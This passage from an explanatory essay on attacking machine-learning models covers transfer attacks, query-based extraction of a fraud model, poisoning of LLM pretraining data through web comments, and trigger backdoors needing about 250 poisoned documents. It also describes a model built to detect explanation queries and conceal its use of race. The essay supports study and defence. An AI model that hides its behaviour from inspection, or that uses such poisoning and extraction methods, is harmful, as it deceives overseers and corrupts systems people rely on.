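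| Attack | Surrogate (ResNet-50) | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained model | Model that cleans its input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic many-step attack, any wrong answer | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% | 8.7% |
| The same with momentum, any wrong answer | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% | 13.3% |
| OPS, any wrong answer | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 60.9% | 88.9% |
| L2T, one chosen wrong answer | 100.0% | 80.5% | 41.5% | 0.2% | 2.9% |
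| OPS, one chosen wrong answer | 84.4% | 19.7% | 13.0% | 45.2% | 39.1% |

The basic attack almost always fools the surrogate but seldom fools the transformer, because it exploits quirks that only the surrogate has. Momentum makes the search less sensitive to such quirks by carrying part of each step's direction into the next. OPS, a more successful attack, computes its gradients on many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the image. The change it finds has to work under many slightly different conditions, so it is more likely to work on a different network. Attacking several surrogates at once also helps. With four, the momentum method's success rate against the transformer rose from 14.5% to 32.2%.

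The figures near 40% for the adversarially trained model probably include many images that the model would have misread anyway, because Wang and colleagues counted any misclassification as a success. This would explain why the weakest attacks all score about the same against it. Attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer are much harder to transfer. Against four of the five defended models, nearly all such attacks had success rates close to zero. The exception was OPS, which, oddly, did better against the defended models than against the undefended ones. A criminal who has to pass as one particular customer can therefore rely on transfer less than one who only needs a forged cheque to look genuine.

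These experiments also made the attacker's task easier, because the surrogate and target had learned from the same kind of public images, whereas there is no public collection of the bank's payments. If shared data is the main reason attacks transfer, the bank gains more by protecting its past payment records than by hiding its network's design, which a thief can guess or do without.

### Model extraction

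Model extraction means rebuilding a model from its answers. It undermines both premises of the argument for secrecy, because an attacker who starts without the model's internals may end up with them.

Logistic regression is the easiest case. The log-odds of its score p are a weighted sum of the features:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀.

The attacker doesn't know the 100 weights or the constant b, which makes 101 unknowns. He first submits an input whose features are all zero, and the log-odds of the answer equal b. He then sets the first feature to 1 and leaves the rest at zero, which gives b + w₁, and repeats this for each of the other features. After 101 queries he has the whole model. He needs exact scores and must know that the model is a logistic regression. He must also be able to set every feature, which a customer of the bank can't do.

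If the model returns only decisions, extraction takes more queries but is still possible. A logistic model's decision boundary is flat, so in 100 dimensions, 100 suitably spread points on the boundary are enough to determine it. Finding each point takes a binary search of 10 queries, so about 1,000 queries locate the boundary approximately. The attacker doesn't learn the scores but can predict nearly every decision.

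A large network can't be solved this way because it has millions or billions of weights, its scores don't depend on them linearly, and different sets of weights can produce identical outputs. Attackers usually settle for an approximate copy. They submit many inputs, record the outputs and train their own model on the pairs. The copy matches the original best on inputs similar to those they submitted and may be badly wrong on others, but they can still use it as a surrogate. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers trained a "shadow" model and used it to evade the email-protection system of the security firm Proofpoint.

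### What Contract And Conquer proves

Transfer attacks generally have no guarantee of success, and Chistyakova and Pautov note that the same is true of other known black-box attacks. Their own method, which combines a surrogate model with queries to the target, comes with a proof.

The attack proceeds in rounds. The attacker queries the target with about 300 inputs similar to the one he wants misread, and trains a surrogate model on the outputs. He finds an adversarial example for the surrogate, whose weights he knows, and submits it to the target. If the target makes the same mistake, he stops. If not, he adds the failed example and the target's output to the training data, retrains the surrogate, and limits the next search to a smaller area around the failed example.

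The proof requires each distance between successive examples to be at most t times the previous distance, where t is less than 1. The surrogate must also match the target's answers on all its training data with a margin of at least ε, and its scores may change by at most γ times the distance between two inputs. Once two successive examples are closer together than ε/γ, the surrogate must put both in the same class. That class is wrong, because the newer example fools the surrogate. The older example is already in the training data, where the surrogate matches the target, so the target must have given it the same wrong answer, which means the attack had already succeeded.

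If δ is the largest change allowed at the start, this happens within about

ln(δγ/ε) / ln(1/t)

rounds. The experiments used δ = 0.125 and t = 0.99. With invented values of ε = 0.1 and γ = 10, the bound is 252 rounds.

The proof also makes the strong assumption that the attacker can fool the surrogate in every round, however small the search area has become. If the target classifies every input within range correctly, the surrogate keeps learning correct answers, and by the reasoning above the attacker must eventually fail to fool it. The proof therefore shows that an attacker who can keep fooling ever better local copies will also fool the original, but not that every model has a flaw. It cannot apply to an input for which the target has a valid certificate over the whole search range. Chistyakova and Pautov call their assumptions mild and checkable in practice, though they list weakening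 this one as future work.

In the experiments, the method fooled the target on all 100 test images in every setting. With photographs, the attacker had 500 queries and used about 300 of them for the first training set. That left at most about 200 rounds, so the guarantee may have played no part in these successes. The changes to the images also weren't small. When the attacker saw only the target's decisions, the largest change to a pixel value averaged 0.153 against one of the networks, above the stated starting limit of 0.125.

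### What secrecy costs the attacker

Defenders of secrecy can best reply by giving up the first premise and claiming only that hiding a model makes attacks more expensive. This is true, and we can estimate by how much. Suppose the bank closes an account after five declined payments, and the thief can buy accounts opened under false names for 10 dollars each. In the worst case for him, every query is declined, so 1,000 decision-only queries use up 200 accounts and cost him 2,000 dollars. The table compares this with the cost of other attacks on a 100-feature logistic model, under the same assumption.

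| What the attacker does | What he sees | Queries | Accounts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the gradient from the weights | Everything | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Extracts the model | Exact scores | 101 | 21 | $210 |
| Estimates the gradient at one input | Exact scores | 200 | 40 | $400 |
| Locates the whole boundary | Decisions only | 1,000 | 200 | $2,000 |
| Transfers an example from a surrogate | Nothing beforehand | 0 | 0 | Price of the data and the surrogate |

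Whether 2,000 dollars deters the thief depends on how much he can earn from the result. In the first section, a kind of payment that passed half the time earned him 70 dollars per attempt after costs, so he recovers his 2,000 dollars after 29 attempts. If the bank notices the new pattern and retrains its model before then, he loses money. If accounts cost 100 dollars each because the bank checks identities more carefully, he needs 286 attempts to break even. Secrecy protects a model best when queries are expensive and the owner reacts quickly. It protects less if thieves can sell what they learn, because many can then profit from queries that only one of them paid for.

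### Making queries dearer

Rate limits, such as the five declines per account, are easy to introduce. But an attacker can spread queries across many accounts, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open new ones. A strict limit also hurts some honest customers, because the bank will often wrongly block payments from the same few people, such as those who shop at odd hours or travel a lot, and they can reach the limit too.

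An owner can also return coarser outputs. If the cheque model rounds its scores to two decimals and the forger changes a patch by only 0.01, he sees 0.80 both times and learns nothing. He can get round this with changes of 0.3, as in the example above. Withholding scores altogether hinders him more, but perhaps not much more. When Chistyakova and Pautov gave their attack the scores of a standard photograph classifier, the largest pixel change averaged 0.122. It averaged 0.153 when the attack saw only decisions, for about the same number of queries. The bank can't withhold decisions too, because a thief at a checkout sees whether he gets the goods.

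A bank can make each query less reliable by randomising its answers. If it adds random noise to its scores, the attacker can repeat a query and average the answers, but he needs 100 repetitions to cut the noise to a tenth, which can be a real obstacle. Randomising decisions is a worse option for the bank. If it reversed 1% of its decisions at random, it would block about 19,780 honest payments a month instead of 9,990. The attacker could try each payment three times and go with the majority, which at most triples the number of attempts. The bank might give identical payments identical answers to stop him from repeating a query, but he could then vary the amount by a few cents.

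The last of these measures is to look for related queries. A binary search produces a series of payments that differ only in their amounts, and the bank can search for such series across accounts. This seems more promising than judging each input separately. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that detecting single adversarial examples is as hard as building a model that resists them. But an honest customer whose payment fails may also try again with a smaller amount, and a patient thief can spread his queries over weeks. To locate a flat boundary, he doesn't need queries that resemble one another, because each of his 100 searches can start from a different payment.

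None of this affects a transfer attack, in which the attacker may query the target only once, to commit the crime. Some protections against one kind of attack even make the other more successful. Zimmer and Karame lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, from 0.1 to 0.0001. The success rate of transfer attacks on a single network fell from nearly 100% to 52%, but that of the 500-query attack rose from 74% to 87%. They attribute this to the low learning rate producing a less smooth model. Its gradients point in different directions from the surrogate's, which hinders transfer, but smaller changes to an input are enough to fool it, and an attacker who queries it directly can find them. Accuracy on ordinary inputs also fell, from 95% to 83%. Adversarial training did better against both attacks than the best compromise they found for a single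 network, but it required much more computation.

A model's owner also can't tell which surrogate an attacker will use, which makes it hard to measure how exposed the model is to transfer. Cox and Bunzel consider it infeasible to test every possible surrogate. They propose choosing a few based on how similarly they and the target respond to the same inputs, including at least one close match and at least one poor match. This is meant to cover different kinds of shared error and so make attacks harder. The proposal is plausible, but they report no experiments of their own to support it.

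### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers settled a similar question long ago. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Too many people handle a cipher machine for its design to stay secret, whereas a key is short and easy to replace. Modern ciphers follow this principle. Their designs are public, but an attacker still faces 2^128 possible keys, or about 3 followed by 38 zeros.

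Learned models have no obvious counterpart to a cipher's key. The weights come closest, but they are harder to keep secret, and replacing them helps less. Ciphers are carefully designed so that nobody can work out the key from their outputs, whereas 101 exact scores are enough to reveal a logistic model with 100 features. A user can quickly replace a stolen key, which makes the old one useless to the thief. If a bank retrains its model on the same data, the weights will change, but an adversarial example for the old model may well transfer to the new one.

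By the same principle, a model's owner should assume that an attacker will learn the design, whether from the model's answers, a copy or a former employee, and judge the model by how well it would hold up then. The owner still has reason to keep the model secret, because nobody knows how to build a fraud model that stays secure once its design is public, as a cipher can. Publishing it would also remove the thief's 2,000-dollar cost. Secrecy is a useful addition to other defences, but it isn't evidence that the model has no flaws, and it doesn't help against attacks that need neither queries nor weights, such as data poisoning.

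### Opacity and explanations

Secrecy only keeps outsiders from inspecting a model. If the model is also opaque, its owner can't inspect it for flaws either. A bank can attack its own model more easily than any thief can, because it has the exact gradient and unlimited free queries. But if it finds nothing, it can't check the weights to see whether it missed something. The bank would like to find every flaw, since a thief needs only one.

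Explanations are meant to help with this by assigning each feature a share of the credit for a decision, or by marking the parts of an image that mattered most. An analyst who saw that an X-ray model relied on the word "portable" would know at once that something was wrong. At the bank, an explanation might show that the model gives too much weight to a feature thieves can set freely, such as the hour of the payment.

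Attackers can use explanations of a model's outputs. Suppose the bank told every customer how much each feature had contributed to the log-odds. In a logistic model, a feature's contribution is its weight times its value, so a customer who knew the values could divide each contribution by the feature's value and get the weights of all his non-zero features from one answer instead of 101. Explanation methods can also improve attacks directly. Wang and colleagues tested an attack that replaces the ordinary gradient with integrated gradients, a method that divides a model's output among the pixels of an image. The success rate against the transformer rose from 14.5% to 24.8%. Another attack based on integrated gradients did worse than a plain momentum attack, so the method doesn't always help.

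Explanations can also be wrong, and people can make them wrong on purpose. In 2019 Dombrowski's team made slight changes to images that barely affected the network's output but turned the explanation, a map of the pixels that supposedly mattered, into a picture the team had chosen. An attacker could use this to mislead an analyst who checks such maps. In 2020 Slack's team showed that a dishonest supplier could build a model that fools two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP. Both methods query the model on many altered versions of an input, which often look unlike real data, so the model can be designed to detect them. The team's model based its decisions on race when it processed real people but gave harmless answers when it detected an explanation query, so the explanations mostly failed to show that race had decided the outcome.

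Whether explanations help defenders more than attackers therefore depends mainly on who receives them. If only the bank's own analysts see them, thieves gain little, and the analysts may find flaws they would otherwise have missed, provided they treat an explanation as a clue to check. Giving every customer a detailed explanation would reveal much of what the bank tries to hide by withholding scores. Honest customers need some reason for a refusal to be able to contest it, but a short one such as "unusual amount for this shop" reveals much less to a thief than 100 numbers would.

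The bank could also choose a model simple enough to read and still keep it secret, as the makers of COMPAS seem to have done. Its engineers could then check every weight, while thieves would have to work the weights out from queries. But simple models are also the easiest to extract. If the model returns exact scores and customers can set its features, thieves can recover the weights with 101 queries. Extraction is much harder if the model returns only decisions and uses features from the bank's own records.

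## How poisoned training data changes what a model learns

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that a model learns what the attacker wants. The attacker doesn't need to see the model's weights or query it, and may finish the attack before the model exists. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known attack to 2006, when Perdisci's team fed deceptive network traffic to a program that wrote rules for recognising computer worms.

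The poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls. The rate he needs depends largely on how much of the model's behaviour he wants to change.

### General damage and targeted errors

Some attackers want to make a model worse for everyone. Nelson's team did this to a spam filter by sending spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate email. After training on these messages, the filter treated ordinary words as signs of spam and blocked legitimate email. A cruder method is to put false labels on training examples, but Vassilev and colleagues note that the attacker may have to mislabel a large share of the data. The owner can also usually detect general damage, because the model's accuracy drops sharply.

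A targeted error takes much less poison, because the attacker has to outweigh only the few examples that resemble his target. Suppose the imaginary bank's training set contains 50 late-night gift-card purchases at one shop, of which 45 were fraudulent. A model that learned this share would score the next such purchase at 0.90, above the threshold of 0.80. If a thief adds 10 similar purchases labeled "honest", the share falls to 45 in 60, or 0.75, and his gift-card purchases pass. In a training set of 1,000,000 payments, that is a poison rate of 0.001%, and the model's overall accuracy hardly changes. A real model also learns from similar payments at other shops, so the thief would probably need more than 10.

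When poisoning targets a whole group of inputs, researchers call it subpopulation poisoning. The number of poisoned examples required is proportional to the size of the group, so attacks on rare kinds of payment need the fewest. Jagielski's team proved that, under certain assumptions, no defence can prevent these attacks.

### False labels and true ones

The thief still needs his 10 purchases to be labeled "honest". He could bribe an analyst to enter false labels. More simply, he could buy the gift cards with his own card and pay the bill. The label is then correct, and the purchases distort what the model learns only because he chose their kind and number. This is clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker supplies examples but has no control over their labels. Vassilev and colleagues consider it a realistic threat. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a file to a shared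 database, but antivirus programs assign its label.

Clean-label poisoning takes more skill with images. Shafahi's team altered pictures so slightly that people would still label them as before, but the network represented each one almost the same way as a different picture, the target. A network trained on such a picture with its correct label tends to give the target that label too. Researchers have tested such targeted attacks almost entirely on images, so the results may not carry over to payments. In both settings, though, having people recheck the labels won't reveal the poisoning, because the labels are correct.

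### Bias and protest

Training data can mislead a model even without an attacker. If the bank's analysts have long been too quick to label foreign purchases as fraud, the model will learn their bias. This may change the weights in the same way as poisoning, but nobody chose the errors to exploit them later. The bank can correct the bias by collecting more data and labelling it more carefully, but these steps may not stop poisoning, because an attacker can adapt to them.

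Protest is harder to distinguish from poisoning. Nightshade, a tool that a University of Chicago team released in 2024, alters an artist's pictures so that an image generator trained on enough of them confuses, say, dogs with cats. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes an online movement that hopes to make future chatbots less useful by feeding them misleading material. By the definition above, both are data poisoning. The artist, however, changes only her own work, which does no harm unless a developer collects it. Unlike the thief, who needs the bank to keep trusting its model, she gains nothing from the image generator's errors except perhaps that developers leave her pictures alone.

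### How retraining moves a limit

An owner who retrains a model on recent data gives attackers repeated chances to poison that data. Suppose the bank also runs a simple detector that flags any payment more than three standard deviations above the mean. Honest payments have a mean of 50 dollars and a standard deviation of 20 dollars, so the limit is 110 dollars. The bank retrains the detector every month on unflagged payments.

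An attacker arranges for 5% of the next training set to consist of payments of 110 dollars, the largest amount that passes. The new mean is

0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 110 = 53.

The variance has two parts: the spread of the honest payments, and the gap of 60 dollars between them and the attacker's.

0.95 × 20² + 0.95 × 0.05 × 60² = 380 + 171 = 551

The standard deviation is therefore about 23.5, and the limit becomes 53 + 3 × 23.5, or about 123. The increase in the mean adds only 3 dollars to the limit, while the increase in the standard deviation adds about 10 because the limit includes it three times.

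Next month the attacker can pay 123 dollars without triggering an alert, and that payment moves the limit again. The table assumes that honest customers spend as before and that the attacker's share stays constant.

| Retrainings | Limit if he controls 5% | Limit if he controls 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $110 | $110 |
| 1 | $123 | $134 |
| 2 | $129 | $153 |
| 3 | $132 | $169 |
| 5 | $134 | $196 |
| Long run | $135 | No upper bound |

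If the share p is below 10%, the limit settles at 50 + 60/√(1 − 10p), because new legitimate payments keep pulling it back. If p is 10% or higher, the limit never settles. After the sixth retraining, a 200-dollar purchase passes.

*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) argues that fraudsters probably couldn't do this. Outsiders generally can't access the training data, and production systems process so many transactions that even many fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to add enough. The example supports the point about volume, since 5% of 1,000,000 monthly payments is 50,000 payments, worth about 5.5 million dollars. But the objection is weaker if the bank sets a separate limit for each shop, because in a shop with 40 payments a month, 5% is only two payments.

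Researchers have tested gradual poisoning on other detectors, with mixed results. *BEBP* (2018) describes "chronic poisoning" of systems that detect network intrusions. The attacker adds samples that the current model barely accepts as normal, waits for it to retrain, and repeats. Each round moves the boundary towards the abnormal traffic, and after several rounds the detectors performed significantly worse. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) studied detectors for industrial plants that retrained only on data that had raised no alert. The attacks still succeeded, largely without affecting the detector's other work.

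*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) found such detectors harder to poison. Its detector was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal signals and raises an alert when a reading is too far from its prediction. The researchers fed it a series of signals that changed step by step from normal to the attack they wanted to hide. This worked for small attacks, but larger ones always caused an alert, either on the poison itself or on a clean sample kept for checking. At one point in the signal, no significant attack worked. This is probably because a network that learns a distorted signal gets worse at predicting the normal one, so it raises alerts on clean data. The bank's detector lacks this protection because a higher limit never causes a false alarm on an honest payment. To notice the shift, the bank would have to keep some old frauds of 115 or 120 dollars and check after every retraining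 that the detector still flags them.

### Where the labels come from

Gradual poisoning works because the model's training data includes what its users do and report. Vassilev and colleagues list a few documented real-world cases, all in systems that kept updating on material from users. At the bank, several kinds of feedback could enter the training data.

Banks most often label a payment "honest" because nobody disputes it within, say, 90 days, which is how the thief's gift card purchases got their labels. If a cardholder overlooks a fraud, it gets the same label and becomes a false example that nobody intended.

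A disputed charge usually gets the label "fraud". An attacker could hurt a shop by buying from it and then disputing the payments. If the bank believed him, its model would learn that the shop is risky and start blocking honest customers. Each false dispute is a fraud that the bank may investigate, so disputing payments is riskier for the attacker than staying silent.

Customer reports can undo the protection that comes from training only on unflagged payments. If the bank asks customers about flagged payments and adds those they confirm as genuine to the training set, the attacker no longer has to stay below the limit. If his 5% consists of confirmed payments of 200 dollars, the limit rises from 110 to about 172 in one retraining, instead of to 123. The bank could avoid this by approving confirmed payments but keeping them out of the training data until the account has a longer history.

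User ratings matter more for chatbots and shopping sites. If a developer trains a chatbot to give more of the answers that users rate highly, a group with many accounts can vote for the answers it prefers. Once the group has the accounts, its ratings are free, whereas the thief at the bank has to spend money on each example. The developer can limit how much any one account contributes, but as with limits on queries, the protection depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

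### Planting text on the web

Large language models learn mostly from web pages, which strangers can write or edit. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses more text than any group of people could read. In 2024 Carlini's team showed two ways to get chosen text into this training data. Some public datasets list web addresses instead of storing the pages, so a person who buys an expired address on the list controls what later users of the dataset download from that address. An attacker could also exploit Wikipedia, which anyone can edit and many developers train on. But Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open collection of training text.

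In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues asked whether comments on ordinary websites could reach far more of the data. They assumed an attacker who has no access to the developer's systems and doesn't know which pages the developer will collect. They multiplied three probabilities to estimate the chance that a planted comment ends up in the training data.

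- **The page has comments: 0.034.** They looked for comments on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.
- **The comment survives text extraction: 0.719.** Developers strip out menus and other clutter and keep the main text, and comments sometimes go too.
- **The page survives filtering: 0.055.** Rules about length and repetition passed 28.8% of pages, a language check passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of the rest.

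The product is about 0.13%. According to an earlier study by Souly's team, 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor in a language model of any size. An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 through, but 96.6% of those pages have no comments, so he would post only about 6,300 comments.

On the other hand, the first probability is probably too high. It is based on pages that show comments, many of which don't accept new ones from strangers. In the researchers' survey of comment systems, only about 23% of the pages let people post without an account. If only those were usable, the attacker would have to try about 820,000 pages. Some sites also block automated posting in ways that don't show up in a saved copy of a page.

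To avoid harming real sites, the researchers simulated the attack. They replaced existing comments in saved pages with their own text and ran the edited pages through the same open-source tools that produced Dolma 3. They posted new comments only on test sites they ran themselves. Commercial developers may collect and filter pages differently, so the 0.13% is an estimate for one set of tools.

Advertising also puts strangers' words on other people's pages, but it did not work as a way to get poisoned text into training data. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in the archive, and 93% of the slots were empty placeholders that a browser fills in later. When they loaded 10,000 pages as a browser would, most of the advertisements appeared, but in separate frames whose contents the text extractor doesn't capture. None of the text it did capture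 came from an advertiser.

### What survives instruction tuning

Graf and colleagues tested whether planted opinions change a model by training five small language models on web text that contained them, such as the claim that Citroën makes better cars than Renault. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's brand than to the same sentence with the brand names swapped. After pretraining, developers normally use instruction tuning, which trains a model on example conversations to teach it to answer requests. The researchers did this too, using conversations without poison. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to the models' preference for the attacker's brand when it made up 0.1% of the pretraining data.

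| Size of model (weights) | Shift before instruction tuning | Shift afterwards | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, and more of it in the two largest models. The remaining effect in those two may be little more than noise, since the largest model shifted slightly more (3.3 points) with a tenth as much poisoned data. The poisoned text in these tests was laid out as a conversation, which a filter could easily spot. Without that layout, the largest model showed no effect after tuning.

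These results are not enough to conclude that large models are safe. Commercial models are many times larger than any of these, and the same data show an opposite trend before instruction tuning. When the planted text made up only 0.001% of the pretraining data, the shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. A developer who releases a model without instruction tuning would pass that shift on to its users.

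But even 0.001% is a lot of text. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so its smallest dose of poisoned text was about 520,000 tokens. At roughly 50 tokens per comment, about 10,000 comments would have to survive. If 0.13% of attempts survive, an attacker would have to try nearly 8 million pages. The figure of 190,000 pages therefore applies to backdoors, not to changing a model's opinions.

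### How damage grows with the dose

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, published in September, studied general damage instead of a chosen error. They trained language models of 135 million to 1.3 billion weights on clean web text with some poison mixed in, either gibberish or unexpected switches into French. For each poison rate ε, they compared the model's perplexity on clean text with that of an identical model that had seen no poison. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. At a perplexity of 20, it is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely options. The relative increase Δ roughly followed

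Δ ≈ C · ε^a,

where C is a constant and the exponent a was not a whole number. Both depended on the size of the model and on how long it had trained.

The exponent is surprising because a simple argument gives a = 2. Training moves the weights towards a minimum of the loss. A little poison shifts that minimum by a distance proportional to ε, and near a smooth minimum, the clean loss grows with the square of the distance. For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ, its clean loss is hθ²/2, and the poison adds a slope of εg. The minimum moves from 0 to −εg/h, where the clean loss is ε²g²/(2h). Halder and colleagues prove the general version for any model whose loss depends smoothly enough on ε and whose clean weights are at a proper minimum. A fractional exponent implies that real training breaks one of these conditions.

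The exponent a determines how much a defender gains by removing most, but not all, of the poison. Removing 99% of it cuts the damage to a ten-thousandth of its original level if a = 2, to a hundredth if a = 1, and only to a tenth if a = 0.5.

Their proposed explanation starts from the fact that rare examples carry much of what there is to learn. Imagine a learner that limits the influence of extreme examples with a cut-off τ. A higher cut-off loses less of the clean signal, so that error shrinks as τ^(−β), but it lets poison pull harder, so that error grows as ετ^γ. The two are equal when τ = ε^(−1/(β+γ)). Each is then ε^(β/(β+γ)), and squaring it to get the loss gives

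a = 2β / (β + γ).

For example, a is 1.5 when β = 3 and γ = 1. If extreme examples are too rare to matter much, β is very large and a returns to 2.

The amount of clean data also affects the exponent. In a simplified model that the researchers could solve exactly, when data is ample, every weight learns from many clean examples, which dilute the poison. When data is scarce, some weight may learn almost entirely from a single poisoned example. For one typical distribution of rare examples, a is 1 with ample data and 0.5 with scarce data.

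The link to language models is more speculative. Halder and colleagues suggest that training length acts as the cut-off, because longer training picks up weaker patterns, where a little poison changes the weights a lot. They say several assumptions behind this still need testing. They also used higher poison rates than studies of targeted attacks do, and they warn that the law may not hold for very small ε, so a developer can't use it to predict the effect of 250 documents.

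### Records, robust training and filters

A provenance record states where each piece of training data came from, when the developer collected it and who has changed it since. It would help against attacks that use expired web addresses. If a dataset's creators publish a cryptographic fingerprint of every page along with its address, anyone who downloads a page later can check that it hasn't changed. But the page may already have contained poison when the fingerprint was made. Developers also usually judge whole pages, so a planted comment gets the same trust as the site it appears on. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text, trusting pages less if strangers can post on them without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. Dropping all comments would be simpler but would also remove a great deal of genuine conversation.

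Records also help after an attack. If the bank knows which account each payment and label came from, it can trace a strange decision back to the examples that caused it, delete everything those accounts supplied, and retrain the model.

Robust training limits the effect of poisoned data that gets in. The bank could replace the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with 1.48 times the median distance from the median, which gives the same number when amounts follow a bell curve. If the attacker again controls 5% of the data, the limit rises from 110 to about 115 and stays there, however often the bank retrains. Paying larger amounts doesn't help him, because the median depends on how many values lie above it, not how far above. With 10% of the data, he can raise the limit to about 121, whereas the old detector had no upper bound. The drawback is for honest customers who make rare,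 large purchases, because their habits have as little effect on the new detector as the attacker's payments do.

Another method, which Vassilev and colleagues list among the certified defences, divides the training data into separate portions, trains a model on each and decides by majority vote. One poisoned example can affect only one model. If 80 of 100 models vote "fraud" and 20 vote "honest", the attacker has to change at least 30 votes to reach a tie, so 29 poisoned payments provably can't alter the decision. The gift-card attack used only 10. But the bank had only 50 gift-card purchases in its training data, so with 100 portions at least half the models would have been trained without any. The guarantee is therefore least useful for rare kinds of fraud, where an attacker also needs the fewest poisoned examples.

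Developers of language models rely mainly on filters, which have to find a few poisoned documents among a huge number of clean ones. Suppose a filter detects 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, and a developer runs it on a billion documents, 250 of which are poisoned. The filter catches about 247 of the poisoned documents but also flags about 10 million clean ones, so only about one in 40,000 flagged documents is poisoned.

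How much this matters depends on whether the developer deletes the flagged documents or checks them. A developer can accept losing 10 million documents out of a billion, and the filters in Graf and colleagues' study already rejected more than nine in ten pages with comments. But the deletions may fall mostly on one kind of text, such as conversations or a language with few pages, and the model will then be worse at it. Checking the flagged documents by hand is impractical, because at a minute each it would take one person about 80 years of full-time work. The developer therefore can't easily learn whether there was an attack. An attacker who expects the filter can also plant 100 times as much poison, or write poison that the filter is less likely to detect.

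Some kinds of poisoned text survive paraphrasing much better than others. Some developers have a language model paraphrase pages to improve their quality. When Graf and colleagues did this to pages that contained planted text, strings of random characters survived in only about 1% of documents, but a plainly written opinion survived in 65%. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that none of the data-level defences they tested reliably stopped one form of poisoning, and they recommend auditing the trained model as well.

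## Backdoors that respond only to a trigger

A backdoor is planted behaviour that makes a model do what the attacker wants when the input contains a chosen trigger, and otherwise leaves the model behaving as it would have without the tampering. The gift-card thief in the previous section didn't plant a backdoor, because his poison lowered the score of every late-night gift-card purchase at that shop, whoever made it.

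Suppose the imaginary bank buys its model from a supplier, and the model also reads the text reference that customers can attach to a payment. A dishonest employee of the supplier has trained it to give a score near 0 to any payment whose reference contains a certain made-up word. A thief who knows the word can include it when spending 2,000 dollars at three in the morning, and the payment passes. Payments without the word get the same scores they would have got without the backdoor.

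### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

An accuracy test measures how a model does on inputs like those its owner has already collected, which rarely contain the trigger. If the made-up word appeared by chance in one of every ten million payments, a test on 1,000,000 payments would include no such payment about 90% of the time, since (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.90. Even if the test included one, a single extra error would not noticeably change an overall accuracy of 98.99%.

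The bank can't try every possible trigger either. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10^15 three-word sequences, and testing 1,000 of them per second would take more than 30,000 years.

Researchers who plant backdoors for study know the trigger, so they can measure its effect directly, using three rates. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs with something similar to the trigger, such as the made-up word with one letter changed, that the model handles correctly.

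Suppose the supplier's employee adds his trigger word to 200 fraudulent payments and 190 pass. His attack success rate is 95%, although an untampered model would also have missed about 20 of those frauds. He then misspells the word on another 200 frauds, and the model blocks only 120. This near-trigger accuracy of 60% is too low for him, because many wrong words also work and someone is more likely to find one by accident. An attacker wants all three rates to be high.

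### The 250-document study

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 language models to find out how much poisoned text it takes to plant a backdoor. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The researchers trained every size on about 20 tokens per weight, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount, giving eight combinations of size and data. For each combination, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and trained each version with three random seeds (8 × 3 × 3 = 72).

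Every poisoned document began with a little ordinary text, followed by a short tag that served as the trigger, and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the tag and normal text otherwise. They had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the tag, and compared the perplexity of the results. They considered the attack successful if the tag raised perplexity by more than 50.

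The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every size with 250 or 500, and the increase at the end of training was above 200.

A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them had 420,000. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, which gives a poison rate of

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%.

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for a model of 600 million weights trained on 12 billion tokens. That share was more than 20 times higher than for the largest model, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length.

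The number of poisoned documents needed varied somewhat, and if anything the larger models needed fewer. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and a partner in the study, published charts of how the backdoor developed during training. In these charts, the smallest models began to respond to the tag after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, and the two largest sizes after about 100 to 125.

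This is probably because clean text contains nothing that contradicts the backdoor. The gift-card thief's 10 payments had to outweigh 50 similar ones, but the backdoor's tag appears only in the poisoned text. Adding clean text therefore lowers the poison rate without adding any examples of what should follow the tag. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

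### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

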